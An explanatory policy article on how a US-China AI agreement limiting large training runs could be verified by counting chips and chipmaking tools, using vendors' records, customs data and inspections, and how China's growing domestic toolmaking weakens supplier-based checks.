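# Verifying an AI agreement when China makes its own chipmaking tools: from vendors' records to inspection on the ground

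## What has to be verified, and why Chinese toolmaking changes the task

In arms control, verification means finding out whether a state keeps to an agreement it has signed. An agreement on artificial intelligence would need it too. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer on their territory may start a very large training run (the computation that produces an AI model) before an independent auditor approves it. Each government would want evidence that the other enforces the rule, and it could hardly get that evidence from software, because anyone can copy software and run it in secret.

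Hardware is easier to find, because developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, working together in data centres. Google trained its 2022 language model PaLM on about 6,000 of them over two months, and later models have needed far more. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched a treaty under which each state would report its cutting-edge AI chips to an international body, with their locations and unique identifiers, along with the machines that make them. Baker meant the sketch to show that methods with a nuclear precedent could verify compliance, and said explicitly that it was not a policy proposal.

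Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a violation takes M chips out of a declared stock of N, one random draw hits one of them with probability M/N, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. To catch the violation with probability p, inspectors therefore need

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

draws in each round of checks. Baker tried this on a deliberately huge stock of 2.5 billion chips, with a violation of 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. A 90 percent chance of detection then takes between 58,000 and 580,000 examinations a year. For comparison, Baker puts the load of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, at very roughly 140,000 items a year. The burden would grow as algorithms improve, because developers would need fewer chips for the same dangerous result and M would shrink.

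The formula works only on declared chips. Inspectors draw their sample from a list, and a chip made in secret won't be on it, however many they draw. Verification therefore also needs a separate estimate of how many chips the country could have made. Chipmaking machines are a better basis for that estimate than the chips themselves, because a chip fits in a hand, while the machines are large and expensive and stay in service for years. From their number, type and speed, an analyst can calculate the most chips a factory could have produced in a year and compare that with its declared output. This limit covers only new domestic production, so chips that the country already owns or buys abroad must be counted separately.

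### Inside a fab

A fab is a factory that builds chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the AI policy research institute IAPS. These machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

Many of the steps form a cycle that repeats for each layer of the chip. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto that layer from a master image called a mask. An etching tool, usually using a plasma, then removes the film wherever the pattern has left it uncovered. Inspection tools measure the result and look for defects before the next layer begins.

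Lithography has the fewest suppliers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest patterns and cost up to nearly $400 million each, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. ASML also dominates the market for older immersion DUV scanners, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Nikon of Japan is the other established maker. For etching and deposition, fabs buy mostly from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Another American company, KLA, leads in inspection tools. The industry calls a step a chokepoint when only one or a few suppliers can make the tools for it. Governments have used chokepoints to deny technology (in 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch to block EUV sales to China). Chokepoints also make it easier to count machines, since nearly every machine of a given kind comes from the same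 few factories.

China is working to replace the whole foreign supply chain. Four of its toolmakers matter most here:

- SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), founded in 2002, is the country's best-known developer of lithography scanners.
- Shanghai Aishengna is a newer lithography firm. Because of it, a count of Chinese lithography machines can no longer stop at one company's gate.
- Naura, in Beijing, sells a wide range of tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and heat treatment.
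- AMEC, in Shanghai, built its business on plasma etchers and has added deposition tools. Gerald Yin, who had worked at Applied Materials, founded it in 2004.

According to IAPS, Chinese suppliers have so far matched foreign ones only in simpler work, such as packaging and testing chips, and China still relies on stockpiled imports for harder steps such as lithography.

### Three ways to make chips in secret

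A state could hide chip production by three routes, in Baker's analysis, and a foreign vendor is not equally useful against all of them.

A fab can declare every machine and still under-report what the machines produce. To detect this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking the fab's purchases of materials, and using portal monitoring, in which inspectors or sensors at the exits check for unreported shipments. A foreign toolmaker can help a lot because it knows how many wafers an hour its machine can process, and if it also services the machine, its engineers may see the usage logs and how fast parts wear out. If the tool is Chinese-made, the company with this knowledge is under the jurisdiction of the state being checked. Foreign sellers of chemicals might still notice purchases too large for the declared output, as long as the fab buys from them.

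Finding undeclared machines in a declared fab requires other checks. Baker would have inspectors search the fab, compare the building with its declared design to find hidden rooms, and monitor the gates for incoming machines and components. A vendor's sales records are most useful here. If ASML has delivered twelve scanners to a fab that declares ten, inspectors can see the discrepancy in the records before they visit. But the buyer named in the records may be a front. IAPS reports that Huawei used large networks of affiliated companies to get around American controls and obtain ASML's immersion scanners. ASML's records also don't cover scanners that SMEE sells to Chinese fabs.

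The most ambitious route is to build an entire undeclared fab. To detect this, Baker relies on national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors) to spot construction, suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections (visits to a particular suspect site). A secret fab needs every kind of tool in the production cycle, so a foreign vendor of even one indispensable kind may be enough to expose it. The vendor might receive an order from an unknown customer, or find that a scanner is no longer at the address where its engineers used to service it. This protection can last as long as at least one indispensable tool has to come from abroad. Once every tool has a domestic substitute, a new fab no longer has to order anything from a foreign toolmaker that could report it, and the other side has only satellites, informants and whatever right it has to demand a visit.

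### The same fab under two methods

Supplier-based verification means checking a state's chipmaking capacity using the records and access of the foreign companies that equip it. Territorial inspection means checking everything relevant on the state's territory, whoever made it. The state reports its tools, fabs and toolmakers in declarations, and inspectors test whether those declarations are accurate.

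The United States and its allies could carry out much of the supplier-based verification without Beijing's consent, because the vendors keep their sales records in Veldhoven, Santa Clara and Tokyo. Territorial inspection would need China's consent at every step. IAPS points out that the American agency that enforces export controls already needs permission from Chinese authorities to carry out inspections in China, and a right to visit any relevant site would go much further than the current arrangement.

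Take a fab that owns twelve immersion scanners, ten from ASML and two from SMEE.

| What the state does | What ASML's records show | What territorial inspection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Declares all twelve | Ten scanners; ASML cannot confirm the other two | Twelve scanners: ten match ASML's serial numbers, two match SMEE's delivery records |
| Declares ten and keeps the other two in the same hall | Ten scanners, in full agreement with the declaration | Twelve scanners on the floor, two of them undeclared |
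| Declares ten and moves the other two to a secret site | Ten scanners, in full agreement with the declaration | Ten scanners at the fab; the other two surface only through a count at SMEE's factory or a visit to the secret site |

In the second and third rows, the vendor's records miss two machines and, worse, corroborate a false declaration. An ASML engineer on a service visit might see the SMEE scanners, but only if the fab lets the engineer into that part of the building, and this helps only if the engineer is free to report them. The third row is also hard for territorial inspection, because inspectors with access only to declared fabs would find nothing wrong. The regime therefore has to cover the toolmaker too.

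The effect of two unrecorded scanners depends on their speed. If, for illustration, each scanner supports 1,000 finished wafers a month and each wafer yields 20 working AI chips, ASML's records would imply a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month when the true figure is 12,000. The missing 2,000 wafers are only a sixth of this one fab's capacity, but they would yield 40,000 chips a month. At that rate, the state would accumulate 10,000 unreported chips, the low end of Baker's range for a serious violation, in about a week, and 100,000 in two and a half months. If the Chinese scanners ran at half the speed of the Dutch ones, those times would double, which is still fast enough to be a problem.

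Etcher sales would give the vendors one more clue. If Lam Research had sold the fab enough etchers for 12,000 wafers a month, an analyst could ask why a fab with ten scanners needs so many. Each etcher the fab buys from AMEC or Naura instead weakens that clue.

### Where US-China talks on AI stand

No AI agreement with either kind of verification exists. Washington and Beijing have only a young dialogue, which has already had one false start. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the leaders' summit of September 2026, described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI and noted that the Geneva channel did not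 continue after the change of government in Washington. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart an official dialogue (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

AI came up again at trade consultations just before the September summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. After the summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. On 10 November Treasury Secretary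 Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had nonetheless agreed on a rule for military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the rule as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The understanding is oral, and VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*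 (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, but it reported no specific commitment on military use. Neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed.

None of these items limits a quantity. Two governments can warn each other of an accident, compare test methods and promise to keep people in command without counting any chips. Trump's newest announcement could in principle go further. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of their content or timing, and Trump has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The presidents' next opportunity is the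 G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December 2026. They are expected to meet privately there, for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report that credits the Associated Press.

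## Counting a country's tools from vendors' records

A count of the foreign machines in China's fabs could start from vendors' records, some of which a US House committee has already collected. For its report *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures on sales, customers and export licences from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. These five companies hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment.

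The committee wanted to show how much China buys and assumed the companies' figures were accurate. It could name each company's largest Chinese customers and state what share of ASML's immersion scanners went to China (26 percent in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024). Sales figures don't show where a particular scanner is today or whether anyone is using it. To learn that, an analyst needs the records that build up after the sale.

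### What each record proves

A scanner leaves a trail from the order to its daily work in the fab.

| Record | What it can prove | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Order and serial number | The machine exists; its model and its buyer on paper | Vendor |
| Export licence | A government allowed a sale to a named user | Exporting government, vendor |
| Shipment | The machine left one country and entered another | Vendor, carrier, customs offices |
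| Installation | The machine stood at a certain address and worked | Vendor's engineers, fab |
| Service visit | It was still there on a later date, and in what condition | Vendor's engineers, fab |
| Spare parts | Someone is probably keeping a machine of this model running | Vendor, repair centre, fab |
| Software update | Which functions the machine has | Vendor, fab |
| Machine data | How hard the machine is working | Vendor, in part the fab |

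Export licences are limited evidence of which tools reached China and where they went. Between 2021 and 2024 one toolmaker applied for 196 American licences to supply SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, or its affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 of them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. An approval shows that a shipment would have been legal, but the company may never have shipped the tools. Another toolmaker usually listed many SMIC affiliates in one application, so the licence doesn't narrow the destination to one address. Most of ASML's scanners ship from the Netherlands without needing an American licence.

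Installation first ties a tool's serial number to a place, and later service visits give fresh evidence of where the tool is. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Records of spare parts are weaker evidence of location, because a part sent to ASML's repair centre in Beijing could go into any compatible scanner unless the centre logs which one received it.

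Software orders can be evidence of how a fab uses its scanners. To print 7-nanometre chips with an immersion scanner, a fab has to expose the most critical layers two to four times, a technique called multi-patterning. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted software that could reconfigure older scanners for this work. A fab that orders such software from the vendor reveals its plans, but Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own, which doesn't appear in any vendor's records.

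Only machine data bears directly on output. The pseudonymous author @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, who claims thirty years in the field, describes a stream of data from ASML's scanners that even the fabs running them can't see. If it includes the number of exposures, an analyst can estimate finished wafers as

W = E / k,

where E is the number of exposures and k is the number each wafer needs on this type of machine. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical ceiling for a recent immersion scanner at 2.4 million exposures a year. If a wafer needed 40 immersion exposures (a number chosen for illustration), the scanner could finish its share of the work on 60,000 wafers. At 20 exposures it could manage 120,000. The vendor may know E, but k depends on the chip design and the fab's process. The same exposure count is therefore compatible with many simple wafers or fewer advanced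 ones.

### How many immersion scanners China has

The most detailed public count, by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, found that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 of these are the NXT:1980i, which can make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning. Another 28 are more capable models, and about 45 are older ones, according to a Russian report, *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). The two articles agree on the number of more capable scanners but differ on which models they are.

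Tom's Hardware warns that nobody can rebuild the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts. For 2024, though, a short calculation matches the Centre's figure of about 90. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and Fedasiuk and Torres take 70 percent of that to get about 90. The match is weak confirmation, since both numbers may come from the percentage that ASML gave Congress. They may also differ in scope, because the Centre leaves out multinational companies' fabs in China, while the committee's 70 percent appears to cover all sales to China. If both figures are right, those fabs bought almost no immersion scanners in 2024.

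Other published figures appear to be rounded versions of the same count. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times cited an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The Centre's series is consistent with that. Subtracting its 179 NXT:1980i purchases in 2024 and 2025 from 343 leaves at most 164 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, and 343 is about 2.1 times that number. @lithos_graphein gives an estimated 350 "in operation", which is a stronger claim than import figures can support, because a scanner imported in 2013 may since have been scrapped and one imported last year may not have been installed yet.

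The figure of 1,400 ASML machines in China combines lithography machines with metrology machines, which measure the printed patterns but don't print them. It comes from Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, and TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) reported it correctly. Some coverage took all 1,400 for DUV machines. ASML doesn't publish the split, so Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* guessed in a later clarification that most were metrology systems.

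That guess may be wrong. Worldwide, 418 of the 583 machines that ASML sold in 2024 were lithography systems. If the Chinese total had the same mix, it would include about 1,000 lithography systems. Most would be dry scanners, which print coarser patterns without the film of water, or other older types, because the Centre's series implies at most 164 immersion scanners by November 2023. So the two totals are compatible. One covers ASML's lithography and metrology machines up to November 2023, and the other only immersion scanners in Chinese-owned fabs, up to early 2026.

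Neither figure covers every immersion scanner in China. The 343 excludes scanners at the multinational fabs, Nikon scanners and Chinese-made ones. Even small gaps matter, including the seven-scanner difference between 343 and 350. The Centre estimates that one NXT:1980i, with the right supporting equipment, could sustain production of more than 100,000 AI chips a year in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C. At that rate, one missing scanner could support production of 10,000 chips, Baker's smallest serious violation, in about five weeks.

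### How the count goes wrong

Used machines are one source of error. Versions of the NXT:1980i are readily available second-hand, and if a Chinese fab buys one from a foreign chipmaker, ASML's sales to China don't include it. If a Chinese fab sells one abroad, the machine stays in the Chinese total. ASML may learn of the move if the new owner asks ASML for installation or parts.

Relocation inside China is harder to notice. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, officially for fabs that make older kinds of chips, but the committee suspects that some buyers are diverting these scanners to advanced production. The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have also stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A stored scanner has a shipment record but no installation record.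 An analyst can't tell from the vendor's files alone whether it is still in its crate or someone other than the vendor has installed it at an undeclared site.

Front companies and affiliates can make even a correct record misleading. The committee found that Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under American restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. It estimates that about $2 billion in sales moved over the same period to companies that Washington restricted only later. The committee did not allege that any of this was illegal. Two of the newer buyers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, have the same Shenzhen state owner as Pengxinwei, a Huawei-linked fab that Washington restricted in 2022. That owner could move a machine from one fab to another, and no vendor would record a sale. Chinese companies can also cooperate without a corporate link, so tracing shareholdings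 won't reveal every way a machine could change hands.

Vendors' records can also include machines that no longer work. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026) cites a chip industry executive who said that Chinese firms take consumable parts from one machine to repair others. A count of serial numbers would include the stripped machine and overstate capacity. Parts orders can understate capacity, because a scanner for which no parts have been ordered from the vendor in a year may be running on parts from another machine.

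Government inspectors could settle some of these doubts by visiting the fabs, but visits need Chinese permission and can take weeks to arrange (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Even if a scanner is slow to move, a few weeks are enough to change what it is printing on the day of the visit. The committee would rather rely on the vendors. It recommends that they sell only to final users, notify the Commerce Department of exports, routinely inspect their customers' fabs and use location tracking on suitable machines. The inspections would catch more errors than the notifications, because most of the errors above arise after delivery.

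### Checking the count against customs data

Trade statistics are a second source that neither the vendor nor the fab compiles. They work reasonably well for scanners because each costs tens of millions of euros. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said China's purchases were large enough to drive the figures for Dutch exports to the country. Trade statistics can confirm a surge in purchases but not the exact number of machines. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft's figures imply a price of roughly $73 million per scanner in 2024 and 2025. China imported more than $35 billion of chipmaking tools from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, so one scanner is about a fifth of one percent of the total.

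Customs data and vendors' revenue match much less closely for American tools. Nikkei Asia found in Chinese customs data that direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion. Yet Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together reported nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in their 2025 fiscal years. Someone who saw only the customs figure might conclude that China had almost stopped buying American tools, or that most of the trade was smuggling.

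Much of the difference has an ordinary explanation. American toolmakers have moved production to Southeast Asia, and customs statistics follow the place of shipment. Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, and Lam is building up capacity in Malaysia. China's imports from those two countries came to $5.7 billion and $3.4 billion. Adding them to the direct American shipments gives

2.0 + 5.7 + 3.4 = $11.1 billion,

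which still leaves nearly $8 billion of the vendors' revenue unexplained. The true remainder is larger if some of the goods from Singapore and Malaysia came from companies of other nationalities.

Several things could explain the gap. Toolmakers also produce in South Korea and Israel. Their revenue includes service work, which may not involve shipping a machine across a border, and their fiscal years don't match the calendar year. The customs codes for chipmaking equipment also include some machines for solar panels and omit some tools that fabs use. An analyst could separate these effects with the vendors' invoices, but not with public totals. A gap of several billion dollars is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, although it is large enough to hide quite a lot of smuggling.

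### What is lost when servicing stops

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could end ASML's servicing of its immersion scanners in China. ASML's service staff would then no longer see the machines regularly.

The loss grows with time. Suppose ASML visited each of the 343 scanners every six months, with the visits spread evenly. On an average day the last confirmed location would be three months old. Suppose also that owners quietly moved 5 percent of the scanners each year. The number of scanners that are no longer where the records place them is then roughly

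N × r × T,

where N is the number of scanners, r the share that moves in a year and T the average age of the last visit in years. With regular servicing this gives 343 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about four. Two years after the last visit, T has risen to 2.25 and the number to about 39. The 5 percent is invented, and ASML doesn't service every scanner this regularly, but any steady rate of movement gives the same ninefold increase.

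Estimates of output would get worse too. IO+ reports that yields, the share of usable chips on each wafer, would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. How far they fell would depend on how well Chinese technicians maintained the tools, which ASML would no longer be there to observe. @lithos_graphein, who opposes the bill, expects the toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna to take over the servicing, with access to the machine data. The Hindustan Times also cites @lithos_graphein's view that Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff. If this happened, a company under Chinese jurisdiction would hold the knowledge that ASML had lost.

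The loss has probably begun for some American tools. US rules already forbid Americans to service machines in restricted fabs that make advanced chips, unless they have a licence. These are the fabs where a visiting engineer would be most useful for verifying an AI agreement. Analysts told Fortune that if foreign companies left China's chip industry, Washington would have "less control and visibility" (Lim, 2023).

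### Whether vendors may share the data, and would want to

The House investigation is a precedent for sharing sales records. Even non-American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron, supplied figures to the committee. But this was for a single inquiry, which published mostly totals and percentages. An AI agreement would need serial numbers and addresses, updated for as long as the agreement lasted.

Service reports and machine data are more sensitive because they come from inside a customer's fab and may reveal how it makes its chips. Customer contracts may forbid their release, and Chinese law may also be an obstacle. IO+ writes that a servicing ban would expose ASML to legal risks under China's Blocking Rules, which Beijing adopted to counter foreign laws that reach into China. Handing a Chinese customer's data to Washington on American orders could plausibly carry a similar risk. The Dutch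 government also insists that export-control decisions are a national matter and would hardly let Washington dictate what ASML discloses.

Toolmakers also have a commercial reason not to disclose their records. China provided 29.1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, more than 30 percent of sales at each of the three large American toolmakers and over 40 percent at Tokyo Electron. Regular reporting could reduce the access that makes the reports useful, because a fab that regards the service engineer as a foreign inspector has a reason to keep the engineer away from sensitive areas and to buy its next machine from a Chinese supplier.

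Beijing could remove much of this difficulty by authorising the disclosures in an agreement, which would reduce the vendors' legal risk and their customers' anger. But access to the machine data and service reports would then depend on Chinese consent, as inspectors' visits do, and Beijing could withdraw that consent. Without it, the vendors could safely hand over little more than the records they keep at home, which end with delivery or installation.

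## Estimating how long China will still need foreign tools

Because a fab needs every kind of tool in the production cycle, an analyst has to estimate the end of China's dependence one kind at a time. If tᵢ is the date when Chinese toolmakers can supply enough good machines of kind i, the dependence ends at

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Suppose Chinese etchers are ready in 2027, inspection tools in 2031 and lithography scanners in 2035. The dependence then ends in 2035, and faster progress in etching wouldn't change that. Uncertainty pushes the date back further. If four difficult kinds of tool each have an 80 percent chance of being ready by a given year, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four are ready is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The same state funds and fabs support all of them, so the true figure is probably between 41 and 80 percent.

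### Market shares by kind of tool

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, tracks Chinese toolmakers' share of worldwide sales. The table uses its figures for 2025 from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026).

| Kind of tool | Chinese share of world sales | Implied share of China's purchases |
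|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), which polishes the wafer flat between layers | 12.6% | 36% |
| Etch and clean | 10.2% | 29% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 28% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The last column is a rough conversion of Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market into their share of the Chinese market. The industry association SEMI estimated world sales of chipmaking equipment at $133 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese state news site ECNS, and the market researchers at Yole Group put China's part at $46.7 billion. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, and China bought the same fraction of world sales for every kind of tool, their home share would be 133/46.7, or about 2.85, times their world share.

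The underlying numbers are revenues that toolmakers report to the research firm TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and modelling. CSET explained in the first edition of its analysis, in July 2025, that the data don't show where a company sold its tools and leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself. A scanner that Huawei made for its own use would therefore not raise the 0.2 percent. A company also counts as Chinese if its owner is Chinese. China's share therefore includes the sales of Mattson Technology, an American firm that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016 and the leading supplier of machines that strip leftover resist from wafers.

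China's share of a tool market can change too quickly to forecast by extending a straight line. In CMP, China's share of the world market rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it through one company, Hwatsing. In ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the wafer to change how it conducts, China lost market share for five years and then gained 2.8 percentage points in 2025, its largest gain in any category.

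China's share of the market for a broad category of tools can also hide a gap in one type of tool. Chinese companies had 7 percent of the deposition market in 2024 but less than 1 percent of atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and is essential for the most advanced chips. Ion implanters also need to be assessed by type. ECNS's *Nation clears key hurdle in its chip manufacturing push* (2026) hailed the first Chinese high-energy hydrogen implanter as the end of a long reliance on imports, but that machine is for power chips, which switch high voltages, and doesn't fill the gap in fabs that make processors. Yole Group still lists ion implantation and high-end metrology, alongside lithography, among the fields that foreign suppliers dominate.

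AMEC's plans give a rough idea of how long China will still need foreign tools. Its chairman, Gerald Yin, said in May 2025 that the company's products covered 30 percent of equipment categories, and that with partners it aimed to offer 60 percent of the high-end ones in five to ten years. Naura and others will cover some of the rest, but AMEC's target date is still between 2030 and 2035.

Company rankings are less useful for this purpose, because Naura could double its sales of etchers and furnaces without bringing a Chinese scanner any closer. The rankings also disagree. ECNS cites a Japanese ranking for 2025, partly based on estimates, that puts Naura fifth in the world, AMEC 13th and SMEE 20th. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* still has KLA in the top five, which leaves Naura out.

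### Why estimates of the domestic share differ

Estimates of the domestic share across all types of chipmaking tools in China range from about 20 to 35 percent, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they count. A Korean newspaper article by 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, gives two figures for 2025 from the same Chinese research firm. Domestic tools made up about 23 percent of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment, but 35 percent of the tools installed in fabs.

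Both can be true if Chinese tools are cheaper. If both percentages describe the same year's tools, the average Chinese tool costs

(0.23 / 0.77) × (0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.55

times as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible, since the foreign total includes ASML's scanners. The ratio also helps with a claim from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026) reported, that the domestic share in etching and thin films has passed 40 percent. At 0.55 times the foreign price, 40 percent of the machines would be 27 percent of the spending, close to the 28 and 29 percent implied by CSET's data.

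It is less clear whether the 35 percent covers every machine standing in Chinese fabs or only those added in 2025. 이 describes it as a share of all the tools in place. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, puts the figure at about 25 percent a year earlier, and such a jump would be very hard to achieve across the whole stock. If the number of machines grew by a fraction g during the year and a fraction d of the new ones were Chinese, then, ignoring scrapped machines,

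g = 0.10 / (d − 0.35).

If the 35 percent described all machines in place, their total would have had to grow by two thirds in a year if half of the new machines were Chinese, and by 15 percent even if all of them were. The figure therefore more likely describes new installations. If so, the foreign share of the machines already in place is well above 65 percent, and vendors' records cover more of China's capacity than the 35 percent figure implies.

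Other estimates are broadly consistent with these two. The market-research firm TrendForce (2026) reports that analysts cited by Nikkei put domestic tools at 20 to 30 percent of equipment usage, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The brokerage Bernstein puts the domestic share of China's tool purchases at under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026. If Bernstein measures spending, its 2026 figure is in line with a share of 23 percent the year before.

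TrendForce cites a Taiwanese outlet's estimate that 18 percent of China's lithography equipment is domestic, thirty times the 0.6 percent that CSET's data imply. If the figures differed only because the first counts machines and the second counts spending, a Chinese machine would have to cost about 3 percent as much as a foreign one. The 18 percent probably includes the simpler lithography machines used in chip packaging, which CSET counts separately and which make up most of SMEE's sales.

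A rising domestic share doesn't necessarily mean fewer orders for foreign tools either. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on fab equipment to grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. If the domestic share rose from 25 to 45 percent over that period, foreign toolmakers could still sell China about $33 billion a year. South Korea has one of the world's strongest chip industries with a domestic share of only about 20 percent, so the share alone is a poor measure of how capable a country's fabs are.

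### From prototype to volume supply

A new scanner passes through several stages before it replaces an import, though news reports often call it a breakthrough at any stage. A prototype shows that the principle works, but it may not have printed a working chip. A delivered machine is in a customer's fab, where engineers may still be testing it. The fab qualifies the machine once tests on real wafers show that it is accurate and reliable enough to make products for sale. Volume supply means that the toolmaker can build and maintain these machines as fast as its customers want to expand.

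ASML took many years to get through these stages with EUV. It shipped demonstration tools from 2006 to 2008, a full prototype in 2010, and its first high-volume model in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began commercial production with it only in 2019.

The reports on Chinese machines describe tools at very different points on this path. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on an EUV prototype and on Shanghai Aishengna's immersion scanners. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays The Information's report on deliveries of domestic immersion scanners. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) covers SMEE's latest announcement.

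| Machine | What the reports describe | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed EUV machine (December 2025) | Produces EUV light but has made no working chip | Prototype |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | SMIC has been testing it since September 2025 | Delivered for testing |
| Shanghai Aishengna's immersion scanner | First units due in 2026 at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT; about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | Early deliveries |
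| SMEE's front-end scanners (November 2026) | Over 90% of key components domestic, "advancing into volume production" | Company claim; no customer or quantity |

The two immersion scanners may be versions of one machine, because the project behind the 2026 deliveries brought in Yuliangsheng's development team.

ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026, so China's five would equal less than 4 percent of that. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 169 machines. Twenty Chinese scanners would equal about 12 percent of that capacity, and less than a quarter of the roughly 90 machines ASML sold to Chinese chipmakers in 2024. The Chinese machines trail ASML's in performance and reliability, and a fab may need months to qualify one on a live production line.

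They also depend on foreign suppliers. ChinaTechNews reports that they rely on critical parts from Japan and that supplier delays have held down output this year. Tom's Hardware points out that each scanner also needs a coater to prepare the wafers, a suitable photoresist (the light-sensitive layer) and a laser before it can print anything. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist for DUV machines, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. These suppliers could replace ASML in verification, but less effectively. A Japanese company that sells parts to Aishengna could estimate how many scanners Aishengna is building, but it wouldn't know which fabs receive them.

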